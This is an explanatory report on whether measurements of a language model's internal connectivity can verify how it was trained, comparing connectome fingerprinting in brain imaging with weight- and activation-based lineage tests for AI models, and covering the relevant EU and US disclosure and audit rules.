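# Can the internal connectivity of an AI model verify how it was trained?

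## Training claims and what an auditor can examine

Training verification means checking a developer's claims about how it trained an AI model. A company may say that it trained a language model from scratch, or that it excluded certain text from the training data, and people who rely on these claims usually have only the company's word. Aguirre and Millet (2024) pointed out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a provider could present a false or incomplete training set without outsiders being able to tell. Engineers have since developed methods that use records kept during training to prove how a model was trained. But many models have no such records, or have owners who will not share them, which leaves an auditor with at most the finished model to examine. One idea for these cases, which has a counterpart in brain research, is to measure how strongly the model's parts connect with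 one another and try to infer from the pattern how the model was trained.

### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each add to a running list of numbers for every token. The weights are learned numbers that set how strongly parts of the network affect one another, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with every input. An attention head is a small unit inside a layer that compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a share of attention, and copies more information from those with larger shares. For example, a head might carry a person's name from the start of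 a sentence to a pronoun near its end.

Training usually starts from random weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The result is a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same procedure on a much smaller collection of example answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of that stage. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Group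 relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant that samples several answers to one question and compares each score with the group's average. If the average is 0.25, an answer that scores 1 becomes more likely and an answer that scores 0 becomes less likely.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to run any of these later stages with fewer computing resources. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may acquire much of the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of its weights.

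A model's training regime consists of the data, the objective, the order of the stages and the amount of training. Practitioners describe regimes loosely. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) catalogues 48 techniques and notes that "fine-tuning" can mean updating every weight, only some layers, or an adapter. A developer who says that it "only fine-tuned" a model has told an auditor little, so the two should agree on what the term means before anyone tests the claim.

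### What developers claim

Some claims concern a model's origin. "Trained from scratch" means that the developer started from random weights rather than another model's. Critics of the South Korean company Upstage disputed this claim about its model Solar. Developers may also claim to have used certain data, a certain method, or a certain amount of computing power. Or they may claim not to have trained on certain material, such as copyrighted novels, questions from the benchmark on which the model later scored well, or outputs from a competitor's system.

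*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for signed statements that travel with a model, breaks the positive claims down further into the identities and versions of the datasets, the training code, the software environment, the main settings (such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds), the type of chip, and the times and logs of the run. A developer can record all of these during the run, but some may not leave a mark on the finished weights. The version of a chip's driver software very probably leaves none that anyone could recognise, whereas the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might.

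Even if a model's connectivity showed how it was trained, that information may be less useful than it seems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes a similar point about the secure devices it proposes, which would record what AI chips do. It raises the possibility of checking whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but notes that this fact alone may not be very useful without a better understanding of how training methods affect safety.

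Claims that something was absent from training are the hardest to verify. One clear trace is enough to show that a developer used a text, but to show that it did not, an auditor has to rule out every point at which the text could have entered, including points the developer never mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for treaties between states. A verifier must check both that the developer described its declared uses of computing power accurately and that no undeclared uses exist, which includes looking for hidden data centres.

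The claim is harder to check with only the finished weights, because a document that appeared once in a vast training set may have changed them too little for any test to detect. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence that a document was excluded only to the extent that the search has been shown to find such documents when they are present. Training records help more. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a record-based check that answers exact queries about whether data was included or excluded. But an exact query covers only a particular text, so it could miss a paraphrase, or material that a teacher model learned and reworded for its student.

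### Who asks for these declarations

European law requires the most detail. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* sets out the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, as appropriate to a model's size and risk. It covers the training methods and techniques, the key design choices, what the model "is designed to optimise for", the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained and filtered them, the number of data points, the computing power and the training time. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also describe any adaptations, such as alignment and fine-tuning. Annex XI does not expressly require providers to identify any earlier model that supplied the starting weights. It also does not require checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) or technical proof that the description is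 true. The public receives less detail. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers list their main data collections and describe the other sources in narrative form.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Whether an auditor can examine a model's connectivity depends on how deep that access goes. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access through APIs (the interfaces by which other software queries a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. Draft procedural rules would explicitly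 include weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

The American state laws focus on catastrophic risk and deal with training mostly in terms of how much computation it used. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of "a preceding foundation model", so a regulator needs to know a model's training history to calculate the total. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new model that covers its release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to describe training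 data or methods. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. This ban covers a false claim about training data only if the claim bears on one of those subjects. Each year, California's Department of Technology must review who counts as a frontier developer, with the aim of reaching definitions that outside parties can verify.

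New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same reporting duties from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) lists these duties, which also don't cover data or method. The Act's amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts computing power as California does.

Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the governor's signature lets the auditor see all materials "reasonably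 necessary" for that job. An auditor could perhaps argue that this includes weights or training logs, but the bill does not list them.

### Four levels of access

What an auditor can test depends on what the developer provides. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a fully published training run, sorts today's models into closed models that users reach through an API, open-weight models, and open-source models whose training process is public. For audits, it helps to add a category between open-weight and open-source, where the auditor has both a base model and the model the developer made from it.

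An auditor who has access only to a model's outputs can question the model and study its answers, but cannot compute its internal connectivity. Aguirre and Millet describe another weakness of output-only access, which is that a provider could have one model certified and then deploy a different one.

An auditor with the final weights can run the model on any text, record every activation, and compare the model with others whose weights are available. But the weights are only the end state of training, with no record of how the model reached it. Pre-training is usually by far the longest stage, and its effects may hide those of later stages.

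An auditor who has the base model can isolate the changes made in post-training by computing ΔW = W(final) − W(base). For example, if the developer trained one LoRA adapter of rank 16 and merged it into the weights, each matrix in ΔW has a rank of at most 16, apart from rounding errors. Training all the weights would ordinarily produce a higher rank. The auditor has to know that the base model is the true starting point. If post-training had several stages, ΔW is the sum of their changes, and the auditor cannot separate them without an intermediate checkpoint.

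At the deepest level, the auditor has the full training record: the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that re-running parts of the training from this record makes it possible to check practically all the properties of the training run, from the architecture to the data. The developer has to give the whole record to a data centre that both sides trust. Connectivity is of interest mainly at the two middle levels, where the auditor can look inside the model but has no record to replay.

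### Connectivity in a brain and in a transformer

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of connectivity, and both carry over to artificial networks. Structural connectivity is how strongly one part can influence another, computed from the wiring. In a brain, a researcher might estimate how many nerve fibres join the left and right motor areas, using a type of MRI scan that tracks the movement of water along the fibres. Functional connectivity is how closely the activity of two parts rises and falls together. To measure it, the researcher would record activity in the same two areas for some minutes and compute the correlation. The two measures can differ, since areas with no direct fibres between them may still have correlated activity if a third area drives both.

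In a transformer the wiring is the weights. Take a head A in an early layer and a head B in a later one. A writes its result into the running list of numbers through an output matrix, O, and B reads from the list through an input matrix, I. A simple measure of the structural connection from A to B is

‖I·O‖ / (‖I‖ × ‖O‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the overall size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Shrink the list to two numbers to see how this works. If A writes only to the first number, in the direction (1, 0), and B reads in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the measure is 0.6. If B reads only the second number, it is 0, and nothing A writes reaches B directly. Influence of this sort runs one way, from earlier layers to later ones, whereas the MRI estimate gives no direction.

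To measure functional connectivity, the auditor runs the model on a set of texts. Suppose the strength of A's output on four sentences is 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the strength of B's is 2, 5, 4 and 9. The correlation is about 0.96. As in the brain, this does not show that A acts on B, since both might simply respond to quotation marks. The correlation also depends on the texts and could be quite different with others, while the structural measure depends on the weights alone. Anyone comparing two models by functional connectivity therefore has to give both the same inputs.

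### Identity, lineage and regime

Here, a signature is any measurement of a model's internals that someone hopes will reveal where the model came from. An auditor might use one to determine the model's identity (whether it is the same model the auditor examined last month), lineage (which earlier model's weights, if any, the developer built on), or regime (what training it received).

Verifying one of these does not verify the others. If two developers take the same base model and give it a light round of post-training, one with DPO and the other with GRPO, their models will have nearly identical weights. A signature that matches the two models detects their shared lineage but may miss the difference in regime. If one developer instead runs the same recipe twice from different random starting weights, the two models share a regime but not a lineage, and a test that compares weights position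 by position may find no similarity. In distillation, the student takes none of the teacher's weights, so the teacher is part of the student's regime, as a source of data, and not part of its lineage.

A test can be much better at refuting a training claim than at confirming it. Repeated runs of one recipe give somewhat different models, and the spread among them is the rerun band. Suppose the band covers the signatures of 95 per cent of honest runs of the claimed recipe, but also those of 60 per cent of runs of a rival recipe. A result outside the band is then eight times as likely under the rival recipe (40 per cent against 5), which is serious evidence against the claim. A result inside the band is only about 1.6 times as likely under the claimed recipe (95 per cent against 60), so it gives the auditor little more reason to believe the developer than before the test. It would be stronger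 evidence for the claim if the rival recipe seldom gave signatures inside the band, but to know how often it does, the auditor needs to have trained or obtained models made by that recipe too.

The claim that a model was "trained from scratch" is easier to refute than to confirm, because it means that the developer did not start from an existing model's weights. A close match with an older model's weights can refute it. If the auditor finds no match among the models tried, the developer may still have started from a model the auditor did not have, or altered the weights enough to hide their origin.

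## Brain studies of identity, reliability and past training

Neuroscientists have looked for individual signatures in brain connectivity since at least the mid-2010s, and most of their success has been with identity. They can often tell whether two scans came from the same person. They know much less about whether a scan shows what someone has learned or practised, which is the closest counterpart to an AI model's training regime.

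### Matching a scan to a person

The usual method is connectome fingerprinting. A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. *Brain activity is as unique* (Finn, 2015) describes the experiment that made the method well known. Finn's group at Yale University used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as an indirect measure of nerve activity. According to Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Can Identify an Individual out of a Crowd*, the group used scans from 126 healthy young adults and divided each brain into 268 regions.

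The scanner gives a series of readings for each of 268 brain regions. The researchers correlate the series of every pair of regions, so a person's profile is a list of 35,778 correlations. They compute profiles for everyone from scans on two different days. To identify a profile from the second day, they correlate it with each profile from the first day and pick the person whose profile gives the highest correlation. For example, if the new profile correlates at 0.7 with Anna's first-day profile and at no more than 0.5 with anyone else's, they identify it as Anna's.

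This method picked the right person more than 90 per cent of the time when the volunteers rested in the scanner on both days, according to *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes* (Amico and Goñi, 2018). When one or both scans came from a task, such as a memory test, accuracy was between 54 and 87 per cent. A random guess among 126 people would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, so even 54 per cent is far above chance. But the drop shows that a profile depends partly on what the person is doing, much as a language model's functional connectivity depends on the text it is processing.

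The method needs only a small part of the profile. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) used 3,333 scans of 835 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, and a finer map with 64,620 connections. They used half of the data to rank the connections by how much each varied between people, relative to how much it varied between scans of the same person. The top 40 connections alone were enough to identify the people in the other half with high accuracy.

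But none of those 40 was necessary. Sets of 323 connections drawn at random gave more than 98 per cent accuracy on average. So did many sets of roughly 400 to 650 connections that left out the most distinctive quarter of the connectome. Of all connections, 99.98 per cent varied more between people than within the same person, though typically not by much (the median ratio was 1.45). Identity seems to be spread thinly over the whole brain, so almost any sample of connections can detect it. A successful match therefore gives little idea of what made one person's brain different from another's.

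An identification rate counts how often the right person comes first and ignores the margin. Amico and Goñi therefore proposed a continuous score. They take N people with two scans each and fill an N × N table with the correlations between every first scan and every second scan. The average along the diagonal, where both scans come from the same person, is I_self. The average of all the other entries is I_others. The score, which they call differential identifiability, is

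I_diff = (I_self − I_others) × 100.

If a person's two scans correlate at 0.65 on average and two different people's at 0.45, I_diff is 20. Whether 20 is good depends on how much individual correlations vary around those averages, which the score leaves out. Amico and Goñi used I_diff mainly as a target to maximize. They broke down the profiles of 100 unrelated people into a ranked list of common patterns, rebuilt each profile from the top of the list, and looked for the cut-off that gave the highest I_diff. They reasoned that the lowest-ranked patterns are mostly noise. Rebuilding the profiles this way improved identifiability at rest and in all seven tasks they examined.

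In all these experiments, the right person was among the candidates, and the method always picked one of them. An auditor often can't be sure that the true match is among the candidates. *Evaluating the replicability, specificity, and generalizability of connectome fingerprints* (2017) pointed out that the original experiment had not tested specificity, which is how well a method rejects false matches.

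Jalbrzikowski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting accuracy in youths and adults is similar*, ran a test that allowed "no match" as an answer. They counted two scans as a match only if their correlation exceeded a threshold, and they tried many thresholds. Their 140 volunteers, aged 12 to 30, had two eight-minute scans on one day, and 93 had usable scans from a second visit about a year and a half later. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pair of scans from one person correlates more highly than a random pair from two people. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.97 for scans on the same day and 0.91 for scans about a year and a half apart.

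Those figures are high, but false pairs greatly outnumber true ones in any such search. This experiment had 532 pairs of scans from the same person and 98,258 from different people. A threshold that wrongly accepted only 1 per cent of the false pairs would produce about 983 false matches, more than the total number of true pairs.

### How unreliable connections make a reliable pattern

Single connections are much less dependable than the whole profile. Neuroscientists usually measure test-retest reliability by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Take one connection and d scans of each person. The between-subject mean square, MSb, grows with the distance between different people's averages, and the within-subject mean square, MSw, grows with the disagreement between scans of the same person. *Improving the Test-Retest Reliability of Resting State fMRI* gives the formula as

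ICC = (MSb − MSw) / (MSb + (d − 1) × MSw).

If B is the variance of stable differences between people and W is the variance from scan to scan, MSw averages W and MSb averages W + d × B. The ICC formula then reduces to B / (B + W), the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between people. For example, if everyone has two scans, MSb is 9 and MSw is 5, the ICC is 4/14, or about 0.29.

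That is the typical value. Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019), in *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity*, carried out the first meta-analysis of the subject and found an average ICC of 0.29 for single connections. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2011), in *Graph Theoretical Analysis of Functional Brain Networks*, found a mean of around 0.25 over 4,005 connections in 25 people. The mean was about the same whether the two scans were less than an hour or more than five months apart. This suggests that measurement noise or moment-to-moment changes lower the ICC more than any lasting change in the brain does.

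Longer scans improve reliability. Tozzi, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days*, used half an hour of data from each of two days for 833 people. The median ICC was between 0.41 and 0.47, depending on how they divided the brain into regions. But only 6 to 8 per cent of connections had an ICC between 0.60 and 0.75, and about one in a thousand had an ICC above 0.75.

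Single connections can have a low ICC even when the group average is very stable. In *The YOUth cohort study*, the group's average profile correlated at 0.95 between the two sessions, while the mean ICC of single connections was only 0.36. The average was much more repeatable than each person's differences from it. A connection that has nearly the same strength in everyone will have a low ICC even with a good scanner, because there are few stable differences between people to detect.

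Such poor measurements can identify people with more than 90 per cent accuracy because small amounts of information add up. For example, imagine a profile with 400 independent connections, each with an ICC of 0.29. (Real profiles have many more connections, but these are far from independent, since they all come from the activity of a few hundred regions.) Subtracting the group average from each connection leaves only individual differences. A person's two profiles will then correlate at about 0.29, and two strangers' profiles at about 0. Each of these correlations varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√400, or 0.05. The correlation for a true match is therefore nearly six standard deviations above the average for strangers.

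The same arithmetic shows why Byrge and Kennedy needed only 40 connections when they chose the best ones, but several hundred when they chose at random. With 40 independent connections, the standard deviation rises to 1/√40, or about 0.16, so a true match at 0.29 would often score lower than the highest-scoring of a few hundred strangers. But if the 40 best connections had an ICC of 0.8, the true match would again be five standard deviations above the average stranger.

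Accuracy also falls as the number of candidates grows, because the true match has to score higher than every stranger. In the example with 400 connections, the true match would lose in about 0.2 per cent of searches among 126 people, about 3 per cent among 10,000 and nearly 20 per cent among a million. A report of 98 per cent accuracy should therefore include the number of candidates. *Spine-prints*, which extends the method to the spinal cord, lists scan length and the time between scans among the other factors that affect accuracy.

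### Matches that come from something else

A high identification rate shows that the two scans have something in common, but not necessarily the brain activity that researchers meant to measure. Jeganathan, Koussis and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious correlations in surface-based functional brain imaging*, demonstrated this with scans that contained no brain activity. Software commonly represents the folded surface of the brain as a mesh of tens of thousands of points. The team took the meshes of 20 real people, gave every point its own series of random numbers, and then blended each point with its close neighbours. This smoothing is a common step in processing real scans. They did this twice for each person with fresh random numbers, so the two "scans" had only the shape of the surface in common.

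Identification should have succeeded 5 per cent of the time by chance, but it succeeded 98 per cent of the time when the researchers used the connections between individual mesh points. The points lie about 1 millimetre apart in the grooves of the brain and up to 3 millimetres apart on the ridges. Smoothing blends close points more than distant ones, so it creates stronger correlations in the grooves, and every person's grooves are different. The apparent functional profile therefore reflected the person's anatomy. A newer mesh designed for even spacing did not solve the problem. Noise on it was identifiable 48 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent on an older mesh of the same size.

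This artefact probably does not explain the results of Finn's group or of Byrge and Kennedy, who averaged activity over whole regions. When Jeganathan and colleagues averaged their noise within each of 300 regions, accuracy fell to 5 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. It also fell to chance when they kept the individual points but ignored pairs less than about 5 millimetres apart, whereas real scans remained identifiable without those pairs. Real activity therefore does contain individual information, but nobody could have known this from the identification rate alone.

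Head movement can also produce matches. It disturbs signals from many brain regions at once, and a person who fidgets in one scan may well fidget in the next. Amico and Goñi found that movement was significantly related to how well a person's two scans matched in all seven tasks, but not at rest. Byrge and Kennedy repeated their analysis with different limits on data quality and got the same pattern of results, so movement probably doesn't explain their success.

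Noble and colleagues found that reliability tended to be higher when researchers did not correct for artefacts, and they thought this was partly because some artefacts are themselves reliable. They warned against pursuing reliability at the expense of validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it should. When Tozzi and colleagues subtracted the average signal of the whole brain, a common cleaning step, the median ICC fell to between 0.31 and 0.39. It is unclear whether that step removed noise or something real about the person. *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* explains that there is no ground truth for functional connectivity, so many researchers judge their methods by reliability instead.

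The scanner and its settings also affect measured connectivity. *Idiosyncrasy and generalizability of contraceptive- and hormone-related functional connectomes* compared two datasets of women aged 23 to 31. Differences between the datasets, including the type of imaging sequence, affected the similarity of the women's profiles about as much as the features they all shared. If a person's two scans came from one hospital and most of the other candidates' scans came from another, a method could match the two scans largely by detecting differences between the hospitals.

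An auditor of AI models could make the same kinds of mistake. Two models with the same number of layers and the same vocabulary may have similar connectivity for that reason alone, just as two noise scans on the same cortical surface do. The auditor could check for this by computing the signature on untrained networks with the same design but random weights. If these also match, the signature reflects the design of the network, and a match between trained models is little evidence of how they were trained.

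### What a scan shows about past experience

Even a match that comes from brain activity may have little to do with experience. Gratton, Laumann and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Brain Networks Are Dominated by Stable Group and Individual Factors*, measured how much of a profile depends on the person and how much on the circumstances. They analysed data from nine people, each scanned in ten sessions, at rest and during four tasks. They compared pairs of profiles that shared a person, a task or a session, using a rescaled correlation (Fisher's z) that is better suited to adding and subtracting.

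| What the two profiles have in common | Similarity (z) |
|---|---|
| Only that both come from human brains | 0.56 |
| The same person | 0.52 more |
| The same person doing the same task | a further 0.26 |
| The same person in the same session | a further 0.05 |
| The same task, but different people | 0.04 more than the first row |

The features common to everyone and the stable features of individuals each made up about 35 to 40 per cent of the total. This explains why fingerprinting works so well, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants to read a person's history from a scan, because a signature of past training must be shared by people with the same training. In these data, a task changed a person's profile noticeably, but mostly in a way particular to that person, and the effect common to everyone who did the task was very small. Years of practice could leave stronger and more uniform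 marks than a task lasting minutes.

In *Minimal Variation in Functional Connectivity in Relation to Daily Affect*, people's mood on the day also explained little of the variation in their connectivity (less than 3 per cent, and none in some analyses). The paper cites similar results for patients with major depression. Their diagnosis and response to treatment accounted for only a small part of the variation, while the structure that human brains share and differences between individuals accounted for more than 95 per cent.

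Some of those individual differences must come from experience, but genes also contribute, as Tozzi and colleagues note, as do age and health, and a single scan does not separate these causes. *Mapping brain–behavior networks using functional and structural connectome fingerprinting* (Lin, Baete and colleagues, 2020) allows a rough comparison between identifying people and detecting what they have learned. The study identified its 144 volunteers from functional connectivity with 90 per cent accuracy. The correlation between functional connectivity and vocabulary test scores, one of the strongest links to behaviour in the study, was 0.28, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation in scores. For structural connectivity, the correlation was 0.27. A vocabulary score is an imperfect record of what someone has read and heard, but people do have to learn words, and the connectivity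 profiles contained only a little information about how many the volunteers had learned.

The rescans by Jalbrzikowski and colleagues suggest the same. Teenagers and young adults learn a great deal in a year and a half, yet the method could still match most of their scans after that time. Its accuracy for the younger half of the group (an AUC of 0.93) was not significantly different from that for the older half (0.96). Accuracy did fall over time, but learning is only one possible cause. *Challenges in measuring individual differences of brain function* lists many others, including sleep, caffeine, the time of day, the season and life events. A signature that persists through so much learning is good for recognising a person but, for the same reason, is probably not very sensitive to what the person has recently learned.

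Brain scans show the effects of experience much more clearly when researchers know what happened and have earlier scans of the same person. In one experiment, three volunteers wore a cast on their dominant arm for two weeks and had resting scans every day before, during and after. Within two days, the brain regions that control the arm had become less correlated with the rest of the movement system. The effect grew during the two weeks and reversed after the cast came off. The same regions became more strongly connected to the cingulo-opercular network, which helps to control behaviour, but not to other control networks. Bursts of spontaneous activity in the disused regions accounted for this increase.

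So two weeks of disuse can leave a specific and visible mark. But the researchers could recognise it because they could compare it with each volunteer's normal profile. The same level of correlation might be normal for somebody else. The mark also faded, so a scan some months later might well have missed it. The experiment resembles an audit with access to both the base model and the final model, and it offers much less support for inferring a model's training history from its final weights alone.

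A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group, because brains and scanners change for many reasons. In a 2009 experiment on structural connectivity, 24 adults practised juggling for six weeks while 24 others did not. Diffusion MRI, which estimates wiring from the movement of water, showed a change in the jugglers' white matter beneath a region that helps to guide reaching and grasping, but no such change in the control group. This is good evidence that practice can alter wiring. However, finding the same feature in a stranger would not prove that they had learned to juggle, since some people will have had it all along, and other skills that involve the hands and eyes might produce it too.

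Comparisons of musicians with non-musicians are harder to interpret for this reason. If the two groups have different connectivity, years of practice may have caused the difference, or people with a certain kind of brain may be more likely to take up an instrument and persist with it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-network Topology Underlying Individual Language Learning Success*, found support for the second explanation in language learning. They scanned 101 adults and then trained them for seven days on six artificial-language tasks covering sounds, words and grammar. Features of the brain networks before training, which the training therefore could not have caused, predicted both how fast people learned and how well they did in the end.

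Selection of this kind can produce a convincing but false signature of training. Suppose 200 people begin a difficult language course, and half of them have a certain pattern in their attention networks. Of the 100 with the pattern, 80 finish the course, and of the 100 without it, 20 do. Then 80 per cent of the graduates have the pattern, compared with 50 per cent of those who enrolled, even if the course changed no one's connectivity. A researcher who scanned only graduates and members of the public might conclude that the course creates the pattern.

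This problem is worse because the networks that best identify a person overlap with those that predict, before any learning, how well the person will learn. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the dorsal attention and frontoparietal networks contributed most to the prediction. Jalbrzikowski and colleagues found that connections from these two networks were among the most useful for telling people apart.

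AI developers also select which base models to train further. If they tend to apply reinforcement learning to base models that already reason well, a feature of those base models will be more common among models trained with reinforcement learning, whether or not reinforcement learning creates it. An auditor who found the feature in a collection of released models could easily take it for a sign of the training method.

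The success of fingerprinting is therefore good evidence that a complex network can be recognisable, but weak evidence that an auditor could discover how it was trained. Fingerprinting can use any differences between people that last from one scan to the next, whatever caused them. To infer past training, a researcher needs a difference that the training causes in most people, that other experiences seldom cause, and that people without the training seldom have already. None of the brain experiments described here showed that a single scan of an unfamiliar person could reveal a difference that meets all three conditions.

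AI models are easier to study than brains in some ways. A researcher can read the weights exactly, without a scanner's noise, and can run a model on the same inputs as often as necessary. For identity, this removes most of the variation between repeated measurements that keeps the ICC of brain connections so low. For training regime, exact measurement does not reduce the corresponding variation, the rerun band. But researchers can also make identical copies of one starting model and train each copy differently, which is impossible with people. Any systematic difference between the copies must then come from the training. To show that the difference is a signature of the recipe and not a peculiarity of that starting model, they would have to find it again in models that began from other weights.

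## Comparisons of models that have already been released

Developers have published the weights of hundreds of thousands of language models, many with a short account of how they were trained. Researchers can compare these models without paying for any training themselves. However, they did not choose which model received which training, and two released models usually differ in many ways at once. Neuroscientists who compare musicians with non-musicians face the same difficulty. Most of the comparison methods come from engineers who wanted to catch companies copying other people's weights. These methods test whether one model was derived from another, and it takes some work to find out whether any of them also detects a training regime.

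### Matching functional networks

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from brain imaging to check whether one language model derives from another. FNF stands for "functional network fingerprint", and a functional network is a group of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. In a transformer, *FNF* counts each position in the running list of numbers as a neuron.

The researchers give both models the same ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and record the output of one layer at every token. If the passages contain 3,000 tokens and the layer has 4,096 neurons, each model produces a table of 3,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard way to find networks in fMRI scans, then breaks each table down into 64 components. ICA treats the recorded activity as a mixture of sources and separates it into sources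 that are as independent of one another as possible, much as software might separate the voices in a recording of a crowded room. Each component assigns a strength to every neuron, and the researchers keep only the neurons with the highest strengths, which gives them 64 functional networks for each model.

Averaging the activity of a network's neurons at every token gives the network a time course. The researchers compare time courses by Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values. For example, if one network's activity on four tokens is 1, 3, 2 and 9, and another's is 10, 30, 20 and 31, the correlation is 1, because both put the four tokens in the same order. They do this for every network i in one model and every network j in the other, and average over the ten passages:

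r(i, j) = (1/10) × Σ Spearman(time course of i, time course of j).

This fills a table of 64 × 64 entries. The FNF score is the largest entry.

Meta's Llama-2-7B scores 0.95 against its chat version. Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as Llama-2, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data, and they score only 0.30 and 0.21 against the chat version. A shared architecture is therefore not enough to produce a high score.

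Liu and colleagues also tried several ways of disguising a copy. Shuffling the neurons and rescaling the weights left the scores above 0.98, as expected, because the altered model still computes the same thing. Pruning half of a model's weights gave scores from 0.50 to 0.97, depending on the pruning method and the model. A merged model, whose weights are a weighted average of three other models' weights, scored between 0.84 and 0.96 against those three. But all three descend from Mistral-7B, so another Mistral derivative not used in the merger might have scored just as high.

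Of the changes compared, adding layers made a model's origin hardest to detect. Upstage has disclosed that it made Solar-10.7B, an older model than the one in dispute, by taking Mistral-7B's weights, extending the network from 32 layers to 48 and training it further. Solar-10.7B scores 0.57 against Mistral-7B, and a model that an enthusiast extended in a similar way scores 0.58.

A score like 0.57 is hard to interpret because the largest of 4,096 correlations will be above zero even for unrelated models. If the time courses were pure noise, with 300 independent tokens per passage, each correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the largest would typically be about 0.07. Real time courses from unrelated models will match better than that, because any two models may have a network that reacts to full stops or to the start of a passage. The seven unrelated pairs in the paper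 scored between 0.17 and 0.38. Liu and colleagues do not state a chance level. They regard correlations above 0.5 as strong and ask that the match hold in most passages, but seven pairs are too few to show how often unrelated models would meet these criteria.

The gap in scores between related and unrelated models also depends on the settings. With 64 networks, ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which the paper treats as related, score 0.58, while the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B score 0.38. With 20 networks, the scores are 0.38 and 0.31. Using passages of only about ten tokens reduces the score of one related pair, Llama-2-chat and the mathematical model Llemma, from 0.87 to 0.44. The same pair scores 0.83 in another of the paper's experiments with WikiText-2, so the score can differ by a few hundredths between analyses of the same two models.

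A different calculation in the paper's appendix has a clearer baseline. It compares the 64 groups of neurons from Llama-2-chat with the same positions in another model, then averages the 64 correlations instead of picking the largest. Amber and OpenLLaMA scored almost zero (−0.001 and 0.005), while four models built on Llama-2 scored between 0.32 and 0.89. Averaging keeps a single lucky match from determining the score. Amber's best match in the original test was probably lucky, since the two networks had no neuron positions in common. But the average only works if the two models have lists of the same length, and the owner of a copied model could defeat it by shuffling the neurons.

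### Shared weights or a shared recipe

The most interesting result for training verification concerns Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.54 against Qwen2.5-3B, 0.46 against Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.58 against Qwen1.5-7B, which is from an earlier generation. (The figure before the B is the number of weights in billions.) All three scores are higher than that of any unrelated pair.

Liu and colleagues see this as a sign of shared lineage, but the similarity could also come from shared weights, since developers sometimes make a small model by cutting down a larger one. If Alibaba instead started each size from its own random weights, the similarity must come from something else the models share, such as training data. The result would bear on training regime only in that case, because it would mean that training models in the same way makes them similar even when they share no weights.

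In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly seven models from different families and sizes represent the same 200 texts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which they treat as models of separate origin, scored 0.80, at the top of the range for the 21 pairs. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.77, and the average was 0.69. If the Qwen models do have separate origins, their common recipe seems to have added only a little to the similarity between any two well-trained language models.

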